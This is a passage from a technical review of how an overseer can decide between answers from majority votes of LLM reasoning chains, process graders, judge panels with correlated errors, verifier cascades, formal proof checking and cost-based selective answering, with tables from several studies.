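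### When does the replacement help?

Whether replacing a vote helps depends on how accurate the verifier is on close votes. In the study of how strongly gpt-4o-mini's samples were correlated, Shu also replaced one of the seven samples with a different model's output. Shu used the answer key to count each output as a vote for "right" or "wrong". An overseer wouldn't have the key, so this method can help analyse verifiers but can't be used to choose answers.

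Suppose three of the seven samples are right, so the majority is wrong. The replacement fixes the result if it removes one of the four wrong votes, which has a 4/7 chance, and the verifier is right. If four samples are right, the replacement breaks the result if it removes one of those four and the verifier is wrong. The average gain on one-vote margins is therefore

gain = 4/7 × [q₃a₃ − q₄(1 − a₄)]

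q₃ and q₄ are the shares of these close cases with three and four correct samples, and a₃ and a₄ are the verifier's accuracy on each. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the verifier for gpt-4o-mini, the gain was 4/7 × [0.559 × 0.939 − 0.441 × 0.231], or 24.2 points. When the two models swapped roles, accuracy on the close cases fell by 11.2 points.

If the verifier is equally accurate on both kinds of case, the formula reduces to 4/7 × (a − q₄). The verifier then helps only if it is right more often than the majority on the close cases. The first two rows of the table show this comparison for mathematics, and the last two show it for programming.

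| Sampled model | Verifier | Verifier right, all cases | Verifier right, close cases | Majority right, close cases | Gain, close cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 86.4% | 44% | +24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-4o-mini | 63.2% | 54.9% | 75% | −11.2 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | gpt-4.1-mini | 87.0% | 35.7% | 79% | −24.5 |
| doubao-1-5-lite | gpt-5.4 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 67% | +17.5 |

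The fall from 87.0% to 35.7% shows how misleading a verifier's overall accuracy can be. But it is based on only 14 close cases from nine programming tasks, and Shu treats it as exploratory.

The harm in mathematics also depended on what was counted as a vote. When Shu counted answers instead of verdicts, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9, which was not statistically significant. A wrong verdict always strengthens the wrong side, but a verifier's wrong answer often matches none of the samples, so it gets a single vote and changes little. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still raised gpt-4o-mini's accuracy on close votes by 15.0 points.

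Shu didn't test a process reward model, but suggests that the negative weights Kuang and colleagues found could come from errors the grader shares with the model. A simpler explanation, based on the weighting formula, is that a low score can be evidence that a chain's answer is wrong.

### Learning when to override

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to decide when to overrule a majority. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 1,754 questions, debated them for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 of the questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those. The table compares ways to decide when to side with the minority.

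| Override rule | Rescues | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 |
| Difference between reasoning scores | 7 | 3 |
| Trained program with 22 features | 39 | 9 |

He et al. seem to count every override as a regression unless the minority answer was right. Both answers could have been wrong on some questions, so the true number of regressions may be lower.

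GPT-4o corrected more wrong majority answers than any other method except the blanket rule, but it replaced even more correct answers with wrong ones. The rule closest to a process grader relied on reasoning scores. GPT-4o scored each side's reasoning from 1 to 5 without knowing the right answer, and the rule used the difference. That rule made too few overrides to show much.

The trained program relied mainly on features of the debate, such as how often other models endorsed each side's reasoning. Without any of GPT-4o's assessments, it still made 32 rescues and 7 regressions. Its net gain of 1.7 points is probably overstated, because He and colleagues chose the best threshold for each benchmark using the same results they reported. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a net gain of 1.1 points.

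In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to read several solutions and write a final answer. They balanced easy and hard training examples so that the model would learn both to recover correct minority answers and to keep correct majority answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) compares reasoning chains at the points where they diverge, and improved on the majority vote by up to 5 points.

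Some studies report only how often a method recovers correct answers that were outvoted. In *PoTRE* (2026), a model that combined the work of four agents found the correct answer in 22% to 41% of the cases where wrong answers had outvoted it. The majority was wrong in all of these cases, so the result doesn't show how often the method would overturn a correct majority.

### Discussion can hide the warning

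An overseer might ask the judges to discuss a split vote before overruling it. Shu (2026) found in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* that discussion can remove the disagreement without correcting the errors. Seven language models judged 600 programs independently, then saw one another's verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning, and voted again.

On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, 16 of the panel's 24 errors were on split votes, where the disagreement could have alerted an overseer. After three rounds, the panel made 22 errors, all on unanimous votes.

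Replacing one vote with a partial test run could correct two programs before the discussion and none afterwards. The effect might differ on harder cases, because more than half of the programs were dropped when the judges' replies were unreadable, and the votes on those programs were much closer.

Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity among the judges. In a comparison on 280 programs, asking each judge to look again, without telling it anything about the others, produced about 80% of the rise. Showing the judges the others' verdicts without any reasoning produced 91.5% of it.

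Discussion doesn't always bring models to agreement. The three models in He and colleagues' study still split on 39% of questions after two rounds of debate, perhaps because their instructions gave them different roles and told one to resist conformity. Even so, an overseer should record the original votes and run the process grader before asking any model to reconsider, because a unanimous vote after discussion isn't necessarily better evidence than the 6–2 vote that came before it.

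### How close do these tests come to the eight-chain case?

None of these studies counts how often a trained process grader corrects a wrong answer, or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, when it overrules a large majority. The table shows what each study tested instead.

| Study | What could overrule the vote | Did it assess the reasoning? | Which majorities could it overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|
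| Ma and Zhang, main tests | New chains or programs | No | Any size |
| Ma and Zhang, appendix | A judge choosing among answers | No | Below 80% agreement |
| Shu, mathematics | Another model's output | No | Close votes only |
| Cai and colleagues, failed attempts | The same model reviewing its chains | Yes | Any size |
| He and colleagues | A difference in reasoning scores | Yes | Two to one |
| *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* | A trained process grader | Yes, step by step | Any size, but only average accuracy reported |

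The first hybrid rule from Han and colleagues uses a trained process grader, but the grader can never overrule a majority as large as A's.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* provides related evidence from a learned verifier that scores whole reasoning chains, tested with 32 chains per problem. When fewer than half the chains were right, the verifier picked a right one 92.9% of the time on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, but 38.3% of the time on GSM8K. When most chains were right, it did no better than majority voting, and slightly worse on GSM8K.

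A right answer can win the vote with less than half the chains, so those figures aren't rescue rates. The published totals imply that the majority vote was already right on at least 38% of the Countdown problems in the minority group. The large gap between the two benchmarks suggests that a verifier's success on one kind of problem is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

A direct test would take questions where at least 75% of the chains agree but a process grader prefers another answer, then count how often the grader's answer is right, how often the majority's is, and how often both are wrong. The data may already exist, since Kuang and colleagues scored 32 or more chains per problem with several graders and had the answer keys. If the grader's answer were right in 60% of the cases where one of the two is correct, a study would need about 200 such cases, each from a different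 question, for an 80% chance of showing that the grader does better than a coin toss.

Such a count would help an overseer choose an answer, but verifying the reasoning would require a separate check of the steps. This is because an override that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as a rescue.

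## Do other models, more graders or formal checks settle the disagreement?

An overseer who can't decide between A and B can get another opinion by having another model answer the question, more graders read the chains, or a program check a formal proof. How much a new opinion adds depends on its accuracy and on whether it tends to be wrong on the same questions as the opinions the overseer already has.

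### When another model also says A

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

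Models from the same developer shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, agreement was 2.2 points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, developer and architecture mattered more than accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that the model that produced A and a second model are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, the second model chooses A 80% of the time when A is right and 6.7% of the time when A is wrong (a 20% chance of error times a one-in-three chance of choosing A). Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that A is right by 12. If the models instead choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the factor drops to 6.7.

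Models also tend to fail on the same questions, and the 60% figure doesn't account for this. Suppose the second model is right on 90% of the questions the first gets right but only 40% of those it gets wrong, which is still 80% overall. Its agreement is then weak evidence, multiplying the odds that A is right by only 2.5. Its disagreement can still be strong evidence. If it says B, the odds of B against A are multiplied by 12 (40% divided by one-third of 10%), the same as if the models' errors were unrelated.

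Shared errors also affect grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers they shared with the grader counted as correct.

### What a panel of judges is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones by the effective sample size formula.

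The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though Kohli chose the best judge using the same items, which slightly inflates its score. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

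Unanimous votes were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and the published counts imply that they all chose the same wrong label on 29 of those. Some of the labels marked wrong may be defensible, because a third of the items came from the group on which people disagreed most. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

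In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on that kind of task. Their main panel used five small open models with two prompts each, which made ten judges that counted as 3.5. The table shows other panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
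| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective judges had the most accurate vote, so an overseer shouldn't choose a panel by its number of effective judges alone. The mixed panel's low correlation is also partly due to its judges' different error rates. If one judge is wrong 11% of the time and another 34%, the correlation between their errors can't exceed about 0.49, even if the weaker judge repeats every mistake the stronger one makes.

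Treating graders' verdicts as independent when they share errors can make a result look much firmer than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the main panel significantly favoured the better ones. The result was significant in 79% of draws when they treated the 1,000 verdicts as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. Ignoring shared errors changed the conclusion in 28% of draws on this set of questions, but in at most 2% on mathematics. An overseer who asks ten graders about the A chains and counts their objections as ten independent pieces of evidence makes the same mistake.

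A low average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues took pairs of responses where judges that tend to favour a response for its position had chosen the response labelled as the loser, and reversed those labels. As they reversed more labels, the panel's apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority decisions became less reliable.

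### Choosing members by their joint errors

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that an overseer who can consult only a few models does best to choose the most accurate ones when the models' errors are independent. Otherwise, a weaker model may add more than a more accurate one.

Suppose a strong model answers 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 100 wrong. One possible partner also gets 100 wrong, including 80 that the strong model missed. Another gets 200 wrong, but only 30 of those are questions the strong model missed.

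| | Two strong, similar models | One strong model, one weaker but different |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 880 | 730 |
| They disagree | 40 | 240 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 30 |
| Right when they agree | 92% | 96% |
| Information about the answer | 0.56 bits | 0.61 bits |

The last row uses mutual information, which measures how much the two answers reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. One bit would settle an even choice between two options, and the strong model's answer alone provides 0.53 bits.

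The weaker partner adds more information, but it doesn't by itself improve the choice of answer. When the two models disagree, the strong one is right in 170 of 240 cases, so the best policy is to follow it, which gives 90% accuracy with either partner. With the weaker partner, the overseer gets a better idea of which answers to trust but has many more disagreements to look into.

Turkmen and colleagues build larger panels by repeatedly adding the model that contributes the most information beyond what the panel already has. They tested this with 12 models on true-or-false medical statements. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A rule that only penalised similar answers did worse, levelling off around 17.3%, because it picked weak models early, including a third choice that was right only 66.8% of the time.

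Adding more models also has a limit. If every model has accuracy a and each pair has the same correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.55, the average in the medical test, the panel would still be wrong 13% of the time. Here ρ refers to hidden variables behind the errors, and it's usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.

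### When every model seems to be wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a limit that doesn't depend on such a model. If all members of a pool are wrong together on a share β of questions, a rule that returns one member's answer can be right on at most 1 − β of all questions.

The correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Imagine three models and four questions. In one case, all three models miss the same question, and each model also misses one question that the other two get right. In another case, all three models get the same question right, and a different pair of models misses each of the other three. In both cases, each model misses two questions and each pair shares one miss, so the correlations are the same. But β is 25% in the first case and zero in the second, so an overseer has to count the questions that all the models miss.

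Chen originally reported that all 67 models in a pool failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions. In September 2026, the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), reported that an audit had traced all 17 to evaluation errors, reducing the count to zero. One was a truncated answer, and the other 16 were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "x=5" that no response could match. In a pool this large, some model nearly always has the right answer, but it is hard to know which one.

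A faulty answer key can look the same as a shared blind spot. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent errors into model, grader and benchmark errors, and counts only model errors against the model.

Wrong labels could also explain part of the high correlation between the frontier judges' errors. Suppose three judges make independent errors on 5% of pairs, but 3% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, and the correlation between any two judges' apparent errors will be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on their ten weaker judges, whose real errors far outnumbered the apparent errors caused by wrong labels.

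### Graders in series

Another option is to accept an answer only if several graders all approve it. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses such a cascade. Let p be the share of answers that are right before grading. If graders never reject a right answer, the share of approved answers that are right after k graders is

p / (p + (1 − p)mₖ)

Each wrong answer has its own chance of fooling a grader, and mₖ is the average of the kth powers of those chances. If every wrong answer has the same 30% chance, mₖ is 0.3ᵏ and shrinks fast. If some are much more deceptive than others, the early graders remove the obvious errors and the later graders see mostly the deceptive ones.

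The table shows Han's results when half the answers are right and a grader approves 30% of wrong answers on average. In the last two columns, the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. In the final column, each grader also rejects a third of right answers on average.

| Graders | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Correlated errors, and graders reject some right answers |
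|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 75.1% |

In the final column, adding graders eventually does harm. Each one may reject a right answer, and in this example the answers that nearly always pass are more often wrong than right.

If the graders share a blind spot, adding more of them can raise accuracy only up to a limit, even if they never reject a right answer. Suppose half the answers are right and every grader always approves the same 10% of the wrong ones. However many graders are used, the share of approved answers that are right can't exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. Running the same grader again on the B chains would therefore provide little evidence about whether their high scores come from such a blind spot.

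An overseer can estimate the correlation by grading each of the model's own wrong answers twice. If the grader approves 30% of them each time and 15% both times, the correlation is (0.15 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70), or 0.29. Another model's errors are not a substitute, because the grader may be good at catching them but bad at catching the kind this model tends to make. Han validated the method only on synthetic data. Two verdicts per answer are also far too few to locate the ceiling, because the overseer can't use them to tell an error that always passes from one that usually does.

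### Three claimed solutions to an open problem

A system for finding proofs shows why a second verifier can still be worth having. In *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026), AI models tried to determine what fraction of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost, which is an open problem about error-correcting codes. Earlier work had shown that the limit lies between 3/5 and 2/3. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each claimed solution, and all three had to approve it.

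Gemini approved three of the 12 claimed solutions, each of which put the limit at 2/3. Its review of one described the solution as "mathematically rigorous, complete". GPT rejected all three. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times.

No expert judged the disputed proofs, so we can't tell from this case which verifier was right. GPT approved nothing in the experiment, and a verifier that automatically rejected everything would have had the same record. Ten of the 12 attempts came from a system built on Gemini, so Gemini approved at least one proof of its own. A different model may have helped simply because it wasn't grading its own work.

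In 10 of the 12 cases, Claude's review failed with an error or returned nothing the program could read, and the system recorded this as a rejection. Because all three reviewers had to approve, the proof could not pass in those cases, even if it was correct. An overseer who adds graders should record missing verdicts separately from rejections.

Reusing a grader's criticism can also cause problems. The system stored claims from its reviews as established results for later attempts, and these made up 24 of the 93 results it added. Some of these claims made sense only as part of an argument against a rejected proof.

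### Checking a formal proof

For some questions, a formal proof can replace both the vote and the grader's score. Someone translates the question and a proposed answer into a precise statement in a language such as Lean. A person or model then writes a proof, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on how many chains reached the answer or how convincing they looked. If the question has only one right answer, proving one answer also rules out the others.

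*Magenta* (2026) uses a judge model to check that the formal statement matches the question and the proposed answer, and instructs the judge not to solve the problem. A wrong answer can therefore be translated faithfully into a formal statement, which should then be impossible to prove.

Failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence than a proof. According to *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026), an attempt can fail because the argument is flawed, the translation is bad or the prover isn't good enough. The paper breaks textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises into 26,116 small steps. An automatic solver and an AI agent together proved only 29.6% of these steps in the benchmark's own format, although Lean versions of all of them have checked proofs, so most of the failures were due to the prover. An overseer's failure to get a formal proof of A is therefore weak evidence against A, but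 a proof that A is false would settle the matter.

A formal proof of A can settle which answer to choose without showing that any of the six chains is sound, because the proof may use different reasoning. To verify a chain, the overseer would have to translate its steps into a formal language. Xie and colleagues describe an earlier system, SAFE, that did this for individual steps and combined the results with a process reward model to choose among chains.

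### Does the formal statement match the question?

The checker can't verify whether the formal statement is the one the overseer meant. Suppose the task is to find the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, and answer A is 24. If the translation drops the word "smallest", the statement becomes "24 is divisible by 4 and 6", which is true and easy to prove even though the right answer is 12.

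Mismatches like this occur in practice. *Sage* (2026) notes that Lean's compiler doesn't detect dropped conditions, empty placeholder definitions or statements that give away the answer. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a widely used set of formal problems and found statements with simplified goals or helpful extra assumptions, as well as 16 that nobody could prove as written. An unprovable statement may cause the overseer to miss a right answer, but one that is too easy is more dangerous because it can make a wrong answer look certain.

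*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that no program can fully check the match because only the user knows what the question was supposed to mean. A partial check, such as trying a statement on particular numbers, can still expose a false statement. But *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that this check can't expose a true statement that differs from the intended one, so the statement about 24 would pass.

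*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a text into formal language, back into ordinary language, and then into formal language again. If the two formal versions aren't equivalent, something has probably gone wrong. Rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, according to a separate automatic measure. But a model that misreads the text the same way each time would still pass.

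Reading a short formal statement is usually much easier than judging a long proof, so it makes sense to have people read the statements. In ProofGap, several model reviewers compared each translated step with its source, and a person examined every step that any of them flagged.

The question itself may also be flawed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) includes ambiguous and ill-posed problems among the defects it looks for. If A is provable under one reasonable reading of the question and B under another, the majority and the process grader may have interpreted the question differently, and the overseer has to ask which reading the user meant.

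## What should an overseer do when a mistake is costly?

An overseer can withhold both A and B and pay for a better check, such as a laboratory test or a specialist's opinion. This is often the best choice when a mistake would be much worse than the expense of the check, and the overseer no longer has to decide whether to trust the vote or the grader.

### The price of a check

Suppose the overseer's preferred answer is right with probability p, a wrong answer costs L, and a check costs c and always finds the truth. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the check is worth buying when

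(1 − p)L > c

If a mistake costs $100 and a check costs $5, the overseer should accept an answer without checking it only if the answer is more than 95% likely to be right.

The eight-chain example falls short of that under most assumptions. Under four sets of assumptions about how much the evidence overlaps, the winning answer had a 99%, 86%, 83% or 86% chance of being right, so accepting it would cost 1, 14, 17 or 14 on average. Only the first cost is below 5, and it depends on treating all eight chains and their scores as independent. Which answer wins also depends on the assumptions. An overseer who found all four sets equally plausible would give B a 54% chance of being right, so accepting B would cost 46 on average, and paying 5 to find out is clearly better.

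The rule depends on the probability that the answer is right, which can differ a lot from its share of the votes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that decide when to hand a task to a stronger model. How much the agents gain from handing off tasks depends on how well calibrated their estimates of their own success are.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

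Missing a disease usually does more harm than ordering a needless test. Suppose a missed disease costs 100, a needless invasive test costs 20, and a specialist who is always right charges 5. If the chance of disease is q, sending the patient home costs 100q on average and ordering the test costs 20(1 − q). The overseer should send the patient home if q is below 5%, order the test if q is above 75%, and otherwise ask the specialist.

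The same vote can therefore call for different actions. Suppose A has an 86% chance of being right. If A is "disease", the overseer should order the test. If A is "no disease", the patient still has a 14% chance of being ill, so the overseer should ask the specialist.

The specialist's opinion is also never worth buying if it costs more than 16.7. Without it, the overseer would switch from sending patients home to testing them when q reaches one in six, where either choice costs 16.7 on average.

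Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that a two-cut-off rule like this is the best possible when the check's scores are calibrated. They add that the scores must also be sharp, meaning often near 0 or 1, because calibration alone doesn't tell the overseer which answers to verify.

A version of the rule was tested on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time. Checking every digit with a reliable but resource-intensive verifier solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 checks per puzzle. Using a score that takes fewer resources to decide when to check solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, while using the score alone solved 33.6%. The rule saved fewer checks on the hardest maths problems, where the score was less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

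### Answering only some of the questions

Selective answering means answering only when some signal is strong enough. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows how the risk changes as the overseer raises the threshold and answers fewer questions. If the curve is flat, the signal doesn't help the overseer choose which questions to answer.

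*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compares selective answering with voting. Four models used tools to search for and read documents to answer 200 questions, each of which required facts from several documents. Mehta ran each model ten times per question and drew sets of three from those runs. The table compares a single run, a vote among three, and a rule that answers only when all three agree.

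| Model | One run right | Vote of three right | Right when all three agree | Coverage when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting gained at most 2 points, while requiring agreement gained 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. The gains aren't directly comparable because voting answers every question, but requiring agreement skips around 40% of them, which tend to be the hard ones.

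Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how much a check costs. GPT-5 was wrong on 11.9% of the questions where its runs agreed, and the published figures imply that its vote was wrong on about 30% of the rest. If a mistake costs $100 and a check costs $5, the overseer should check every answer, because even the unanimous ones are too risky to accept. If a mistake still costs $100 but a check costs between about $12 and $30, the overseer should check only the split votes. If a check costs more than that, the overseer should accept every vote.

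A consistency threshold cannot remove mistakes that a model makes consistently. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs and still reached a wrong majority answer. Some of these were scoring errors. About 30% of the consistent failures on the hardest questions were correct answers written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

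For Gemini 3 Pro, consistency in the actions leading to an answer was a better sign of correctness than agreement on the answer itself. The model was right on 86.5% of the questions where its ten runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions, but on only 41.2% where they followed four or more. An overseer can count these sequences without judging whether any was sensible, so the count is evidence about the stability of the process, not its validity.

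### Stable diagnoses and stable reasoning

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of stability in medicine. The team's agent runs on a hospital's own computers, interviews a simulated patient, requests test results, and gives one diagnosis with its reasoning. They ran it five times on each of 551 emergency cases from real hospital records, covering seven conditions such as appendicitis and pneumonia.

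The stability of the diagnosis was the best sign that it was right. Ranking cases by this measure put a random correct case above a random incorrect one 86.0% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the stability of the reasoning and 74.7% for the probability the model gave to its diagnosis. The two stability measures overlapped considerably, with a correlation of 0.68. But five runs can repeat the same bad argument, and the stable reasoning would then look reassuring even though a process grader should mark it as faulty.

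The agent was wrong on 52 cases. With a stability cut-off of 0.90, it would handle 272 cases alone and make 3 errors. Doctors would review the other 279, of which the agent got 230 right and 49 wrong. If a mistake costs 100 and a doctor's review costs 5 and always finds the right answer, the costs are as follows.

| Policy | Errors left | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every diagnosis | 52 | 0 | 5,200 |
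| Review every case | 0 | 551 | 2,755 |
| Review unstable cases only | 3 | 279 | 1,695 |

Selective review is the better choice here because only 1.1% of the stable diagnoses were wrong, well below the 5% limit. That estimate is based on few errors, so the true rate could be about 3%, which would still be under the limit.

The cut-off may not work on other sets of cases. On a separate set from published medical reports, a cut-off of 0.85 gave 89.9% accuracy but kept only 32.0% of the cases. Even changing the software that compared the wording of the diagnoses changed how many cases passed. Each hospital would therefore have to set its own cut-off. Five runs also use about five times as much computation as one.

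The stability of the diagnosis fell sharply when the evidence got worse. The team removed the patient's history, so the simulated patient made up symptoms, and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The model's own probability changed much less than stability did, and for pneumonia it rose even as accuracy fell.

Some stable diagnoses were still wrong. In one case of high blood calcium, the agent settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. In another, the agent's diagnosis matched the radiology report, but the hospital's coding system had no code for that condition and recorded a different one.

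Older models also repeated their mistakes. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o 150 exam questions ten times each. Each model gave the same answer all ten times on about a quarter of the questions it got wrong. For GPT-4, the figures imply that unanimous answers were right about 95% of the time, which is the limit in the cost example. But each later prompt listed the model's earlier answers, so the ten attempts weren't independent.

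### Does a good diagnosis come with good reasoning?

If right diagnoses almost always came with sound reasoning, a low reasoning score would be a strong warning about the diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. It compared ten models on 300 cases from a South African public hospital, using diagnoses by pairs of specialists as the reference. Scores for diagnosis and clinical reasoning had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by 3 or more points on a five-point scale.

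But the same jury of three language models gave both scores. According to the paper's methods, the jury had the reference diagnosis but not the patient's records or the specialists' reasoning. It therefore couldn't check a model's reasoning against the patient's test results, and may have scored reasoning highly because the reasoning led to the right diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the models weren't just matching patterns, but the correlation can't establish that. A better test would have different judges score the reasoning from the patient's records, without access to the right diagnosis.

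*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) grades medical reasoning against a set of obligations that each suspected disease creates. For a suspected blood clot in the lung, for example, the model should look for imaging evidence and consider other causes of breathlessness. The system marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated, and it counts a test that nobody has done as unresolved instead of negative.

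The test used GPT-5.5 on 188 complex respiratory cases, with information given in three stages. Removing the lists of obligations lowered the score for planning investigations from 0.64 to 0.33, but the score for the final diagnosis only from 0.71 to 0.62. Language models extracted the claims from the reasoning and also judged whether the reasoning met the obligations, so an early misreading could affect every later verdict.

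An unmet obligation is more useful to an overseer than a score of 0.30 because it shows which check to run. If all six A chains diagnose pneumonia without ruling out a clot, the overseer can order a scan to check for one. The grader's objection is then useful even if A turns out to be right.

A general critic may not help as much. In the study of hospital-run agents, the agent could consult a medical language model that criticised its list of possible diagnoses. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it.

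### Comparing the policies

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared votes and graders as ways to decide which answers to release and which to withhold. Five versions of a small model answered 500 competition maths problems, giving 2,326 usable answers, 99 of them wrong. The target was an error rate of at most 1.5% among the released answers.

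The team's method solves the problem again several times and counts how often the new solutions agree with the answer, stopping as soon as the result is clear. The table shows average coverage over 15 ways of dividing the data, using the better of two versions of each competing method. A method scored zero for any division in which it couldn't show that it met the target. The last column shows the total number of wrong answers each method released when all of them released the same number of answers.

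| Method | Coverage at the 1.5% target | Wrong answers released at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated solving | 76% | 44 |
| Prompted judge | 72% | 60 |
| Trained process grader | 67% | 97 |
| Math-Shepherd | 8% | 164 |

Repeated solving did best, though the prompted judge had slightly higher coverage at the looser 2% target. Solving a problem again also uses more computation than reading an existing solution.

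The result depends on how accurate the answers were to begin with. If a share π of the answers are right, and a check accepts a share a₁ of the right ones and a₀ of the wrong ones, then

coverage = πa₁ + (1 − π)a₀

selective risk = (1 − π)a₀ / coverage

A single new solution per question agreed with 80.2% of the right answers and 9.0% of the wrong ones. Because 95.7% of the answers were right, an overseer who released only those the new solution confirmed would release 77% of all answers, and 0.5% of the released answers would be wrong. If only half of the answers were right and the agreement rates stayed the same, 10% of the released answers would be wrong. On harder questions, the model would probably also repeat its mistakes more often.

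Lee and colleagues didn't test what to do when a vote and a process grader prefer different answers, so this section reuses the earlier invented example, in which the vote is right 90% of the time and the grader 80%. If their errors are independent, then on 1,000 questions with two possible answers they disagree on 260 and are both wrong on 20. The last column of the table covers a case where they share more errors, so they disagree on 180 questions and are both wrong on 60. Each mistake counts as a loss of 100 and each check as a loss of 5.

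| Policy | Answered without a check | Wrong answers | Checks | Total cost | Total cost if they share more errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the vote | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Follow the grader | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Require both, otherwise give no answer | 740 | 20 | 0 | 2,000 plus 260 unanswered | 6,000 plus 180 unanswered |
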